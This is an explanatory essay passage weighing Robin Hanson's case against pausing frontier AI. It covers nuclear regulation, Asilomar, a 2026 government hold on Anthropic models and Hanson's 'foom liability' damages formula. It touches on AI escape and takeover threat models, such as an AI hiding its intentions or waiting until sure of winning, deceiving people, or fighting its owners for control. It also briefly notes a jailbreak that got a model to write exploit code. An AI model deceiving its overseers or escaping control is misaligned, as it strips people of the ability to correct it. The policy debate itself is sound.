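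These writers campaign against building such systems, but the incident also troubled the programmer Ronacher (2026), who does not expect that agents will soon copy themselves elsewhere to survive. In *P(doom)*, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic now work on such a scale that they can apparently fail to see what their own systems are doing. He added that people can still switch these systems off once they find them. The incident was therefore not a foom, but it weakens Hanson's assumption that owners of valuable AIs will notice serious misbehaviour early.

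Readers had challenged that assumption in 2023, when Hanson described most computer systems as very well tested. One pointed to Heartbleed and Log4Shell, security flaws that went unnoticed for about two and seven years in software that much of the internet depended on. Hanson answered that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers left. His critic replied that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to drive customers away beforehand.

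According to Ronacher, by September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, had all said they wanted to pace development at the frontier. Hanson still opposed a pause that year, because he thought people learn most about AI by using it.

That objection is weaker against a pause that leaves existing systems running. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops training more capable models and moves staff to alignment and products. The company would resume training if its competitors did not stop too. Researchers would have no new frontier model to study during the pause, but they could keep investigating the failures of existing ones.

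## Would a pause do lasting harm, and what did Hanson propose instead?

Hanson argued in March 2023 that a pause could do lasting harm because growth and technical progress were fragile. In his view, rules inspired by vague fears had mostly stopped several promising technologies rather than delaying them. He therefore rejected the argument that even a small chance of extinction justifies a pause, because it assumes that the world would eventually make the same progress anyway.

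Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and that a permanent pause would destroy half the value of humanity's future. The expected loss is 5% of that value, so the pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. Hanson put the chance of a fatal foom below 1%, so on his estimate a pause could not reduce the risk by enough. Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50%, so on his estimate a pause would need to remove just over a tenth of the risk.

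### Was nuclear power really blocked?

Hanson's main example is nuclear power. He wrote that regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept it from achieving most of its potential for seventy years. He repeated the argument in mid-2026, in the blog post that describes AIs as our descendants. When a reader asked which big changes anyone had blocked indefinitely, Hanson called nuclear energy "the classic example".

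The reader replied with figures he had not checked from an AI search tool, which listed 94 working reactors in the United States, 63 in China, 57 in France, 34 in Russia and 26 in South Korea. Hanson answered that the potential was "vastly larger". The reader said the same was true of most technologies, including trains and antibiotics, and asked whether Hanson now agreed that nuclear power was underused but not really blocked.

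"Blocked" does seem too strong for the world as a whole. Hanson's case is better in the United States. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay from the EA Forum debate, Matthew Barnett writes that US nuclear capacity has been essentially flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

In the same 2026 post, Hanson wrote that opponents of big changes have often blocked them in some large region for a time, and that those regions have on average done badly. Another reader objected that such cases are weak evidence about a global pause. When one region blocks a technology, people can see roughly what it is missing by looking at regions that carry on, but a global pause would leave no such regions for comparison.

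This objection weakens Hanson's case because regions that block a technology suffer partly from falling behind their neighbours, which could not happen if everyone paused together. But it also helps him, because he wrote that when people have later unblocked a change, outside forces caused it, and a global pause would leave nobody outside to force its end.

### Has anyone halted a technology and then allowed it?

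In that post, Hanson claimed that we have never seen a committee use its power to hold back a change until it looked good and then allow it. Committees with that power, he said, have typically kept blocking. He also called the powers a committee would need for a global pause "scary huge".

Biologists provided a possible counterexample in 1974, soon after they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. *Trust in Science* says a group of scientists published a letter that year calling for a temporary ban on two types of experiment. One put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into it. The ban was voluntary and, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, lasted until an international conference could assess the risks.

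That conference met at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Participants agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into classes, each with its own level of containment, and partly lifted the ban. In a 1981 book quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, James Watson and John Tooze described a "worldwide boom industry" less than eight years after the first calls for a moratorium. By then, Watson regretted supporting the moratorium.

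Hanson could answer that no committee had the power to forbid these experiments. The scientists restrained themselves, on a narrow range of work, with a conference already planned. But the signatories of the pause letter also asked first for a short, voluntary halt. Asilomar is good evidence that such a halt can end, though much weaker evidence about a global ban that governments enforce.

Barnett lists two other moratoriums that ended quickly, on some genetic screening in 2013 and on gain-of-function research (experiments that make germs more dangerous to study them) in 2014. He also lists some that became lasting bans. Countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958 and wrote the ban into a treaty in 1963, and many still forbid human cloning. Some of these lasting bans may be good ones.

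### The hold on Claude Fable

The US government provided a more recent test in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models online.

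Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same.

The hold ended in two steps. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a limited group, in a letter that did not mention any change for Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day, 19 days after the order.

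In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, so officials could test them before release.

This was a hold on the use of finished models, and Anthropic could keep training new ones. Still, officials blocked an AI system, asked for changes and then allowed it, which is roughly what Hanson said committees do not do. The case involved one company and lasted less than three weeks, so it cannot show how a years-long pause would end.

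It also somewhat supports his fear of central power. Anthropic said the government gave no specific details of the security concern in its letter. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear legal process.

Some pause advocates welcomed the hold anyway. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called it a "clown show" done for bad motives, but valued the precedent because nobody could now say governments can't stop AI. Hanson has always thought they could, but he doubts they will use that power well or give it up.

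### Could a temporary pause last indefinitely?

Barnett made the most detailed argument that a pause might not be temporary. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban it outright, as they have banned human cloning, regulate it so strictly that almost nobody could build it, or keep extending a short pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, after the Fukushima accident, was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

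Barnett expected a pause on AI to be extended by default, because he knew of no way to prove a new system safe. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubted that researchers could rule this out within decades. This is a serious problem for the pause letter, whose signatories asked for something close to proof. People who feared for their jobs might also lobby to keep the pause in place.

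Ending a long pause could be dangerous too. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could suddenly train far more powerful systems once it ended. Researchers call this a compute overhang. Governments that expected this jump might prefer to extend the pause.

Barnett also explained why a long pause would need so much central control. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. By one estimate for image recognition, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months. If an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, progress in hardware alone would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Governments would therefore have to restrict ever smaller computers, and probably the sharing of research. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty,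 that only a "global police state" could keep a pause going for more than a few decades. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think the evidence in 2023 was strong enough.

His two worries conflict, because if only a police state can sustain a pause, and governments will not build one, the pause will eventually fail by itself. Scott Alexander made a similar point in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of the debate. He thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, since global treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or they do not work. He also expected voters who dislike AI to stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops. Using a forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI around 2040, he could not push the date beyond 2070 even when he assumed drastic limits on computing.

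Alexander was not entirely reassured. He noted that California has nearly stopped building houses without becoming a police state, which would have surprised people a century ago. Barnett replied that a housing ban can work in one place, but an AI ban fails if Switzerland alone allows AI.

Alexander accepted much of what Hanson says about regulators. He wrote that they usually prevent bad things but also prevent good ones, and gave American nuclear power, drug approval and San Francisco housing as examples. People who think AI may destroy the world might reasonably accept that loss. He put the chance of such a disaster at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. He was still willing to consider a pause timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, or one that lasts while governments set up a regulator.

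Holly Elmore wanted to go further. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and development can continue safely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. In the EA Forum debate, she argued that campaigners should appeal directly to the public, much of which already dislikes AI. She also led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office. She told Alexander that most campaigners want a long pause, partly so that "we don't die if alignment isn't going to be possible".

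Elmore wants an open-ended pause, which Hanson and Barnett treat as the danger. Her plan also depends on some authority eventually deciding that AI is safe enough, and Hanson doubts that any would.

Katja Grace thinks this danger is small. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a post of 10 November, Grace (2026) called the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little. She also thinks that if we stopped AI, we probably wouldn't wait extremely long to start again. She compared people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argued, people are unlikely to forget about it.

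She admitted that she might be missing something, and American nuclear power suggests what it could be. Voters and regulators can keep a technology from growing even when nobody has forgotten it, and US nuclear capacity stayed flat for decades. But a halt to AI would be harder to maintain, because AI already has far more users and every country would have a strong reason to restart first.

### Hanson's alternative: foom liability

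Hanson does not oppose every rule. In *Foom Liability*, he looked for a policy that would help a lot if the risk of foom is high and impose little burden if it is low. He reasoned that because many things must go wrong for a foom to happen, there should be many near misses for every complete disaster. These are accidents that share some of the disaster's features but do limited harm. For example, an AI might try to escape its owners and fail. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would work to prevent them, which would also make a complete disaster less likely.

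The proposal combines three legal tools. The first is strict liability, under which an owner pays for harm even if the owner was careful. Drivers usually pay only if they were careless, but courts apply the stricter rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Hanson thought it suited AI because nobody knows how much care is enough. He added punitive damages because some harms go unpunished. Owners would also have to carry insurance, so they could pay even if the damages exceeded their own wealth.

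Hanson gave a formula for the damages:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the owner owes, and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum, greater than zero, that lawmakers add to the harm. F is a multiplier greater than one, which they also choose. N is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
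- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Suppose an accident does $10 million of harm, and lawmakers have set M at $1 million and F at 2. With none of the conditions present, the formula gives $11 million. With three, that sum doubles three times, to $88 million. With all eight, it reaches about $2.8 billion. If F were 3 instead, it would reach about $72 billion, so the choice of F matters a great deal. M matters most when the harm is small. An accident that met all eight conditions but did only $10,000 of damage would still cost the owner about $259 million.

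One reader predicted arguments over what counts as a single accident. With the same values of M and F, the owner would owe $704 million for a $10 million accident that met six conditions. If the owner's lawyers could split it into two $5 million accidents that met three conditions each, the total would fall to $96 million.

Yudkowsky wrote that if countries enforced the proposal worldwide, "I could see it actually helping". Worldwide enforcement would be difficult, because it would require much of the same international cooperation as a pause.

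Peter McCluskey first thought Hanson's proposal amounted to a near-total ban on human-level AI. In *Foom Liability*, he came to see it as a modest improvement on any likely pause. Insurers would lose money if they misjudged the danger, so he expected them to study it more carefully than politicians would. He suggested that the most ambitious laboratories should insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

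McCluskey did not expect Hanson's alternative to work smoothly. Assuming an international agreement, he gave a 55% chance that it would act as a leaky ban, which cautious companies would obey and reckless ones would evade. He gave only a 10% chance to the outcome he hoped for, a delay of a year or two with more safety research. He also gave a 5% chance to a permanent ban, and recalled that liability rules had held back innovation in small aircraft. The alternative could therefore cause some of the lasting harm that Hanson fears from a pause, though McCluskey thought this unlikely.

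The proposal also does little about a catastrophe without earlier near misses. One of Hanson's readers argued that people who fear foom expect this kind of catastrophe, because an AI clever enough to take over would be clever enough to wait until it was sure of winning. Nobody can collect damages after extinction, and even a lesser disaster could bankrupt the owner and its insurer. McCluskey guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive. He still thought it could restrain companies that are too confident that they won't cause extinction but take the cost of medium-sized accidents seriously.

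Hanson replied that if near misses are rare, lawsuits will be rare too, and the rule will have only a modest effect on the industry. This answers the worry about cost, but it means the rule would do little in the scenario pause advocates fear most. Another reader warned that a company that caught its AI trying to escape would have a strong reason to hide the attempt. Hanson answered that companies would still try to prevent near misses that nobody notices, because the same precautions prevent the ones people notice.

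Hanson would deal with job losses separately, through insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs. A reader asked who would sell such a policy and who could afford to pay the claims.
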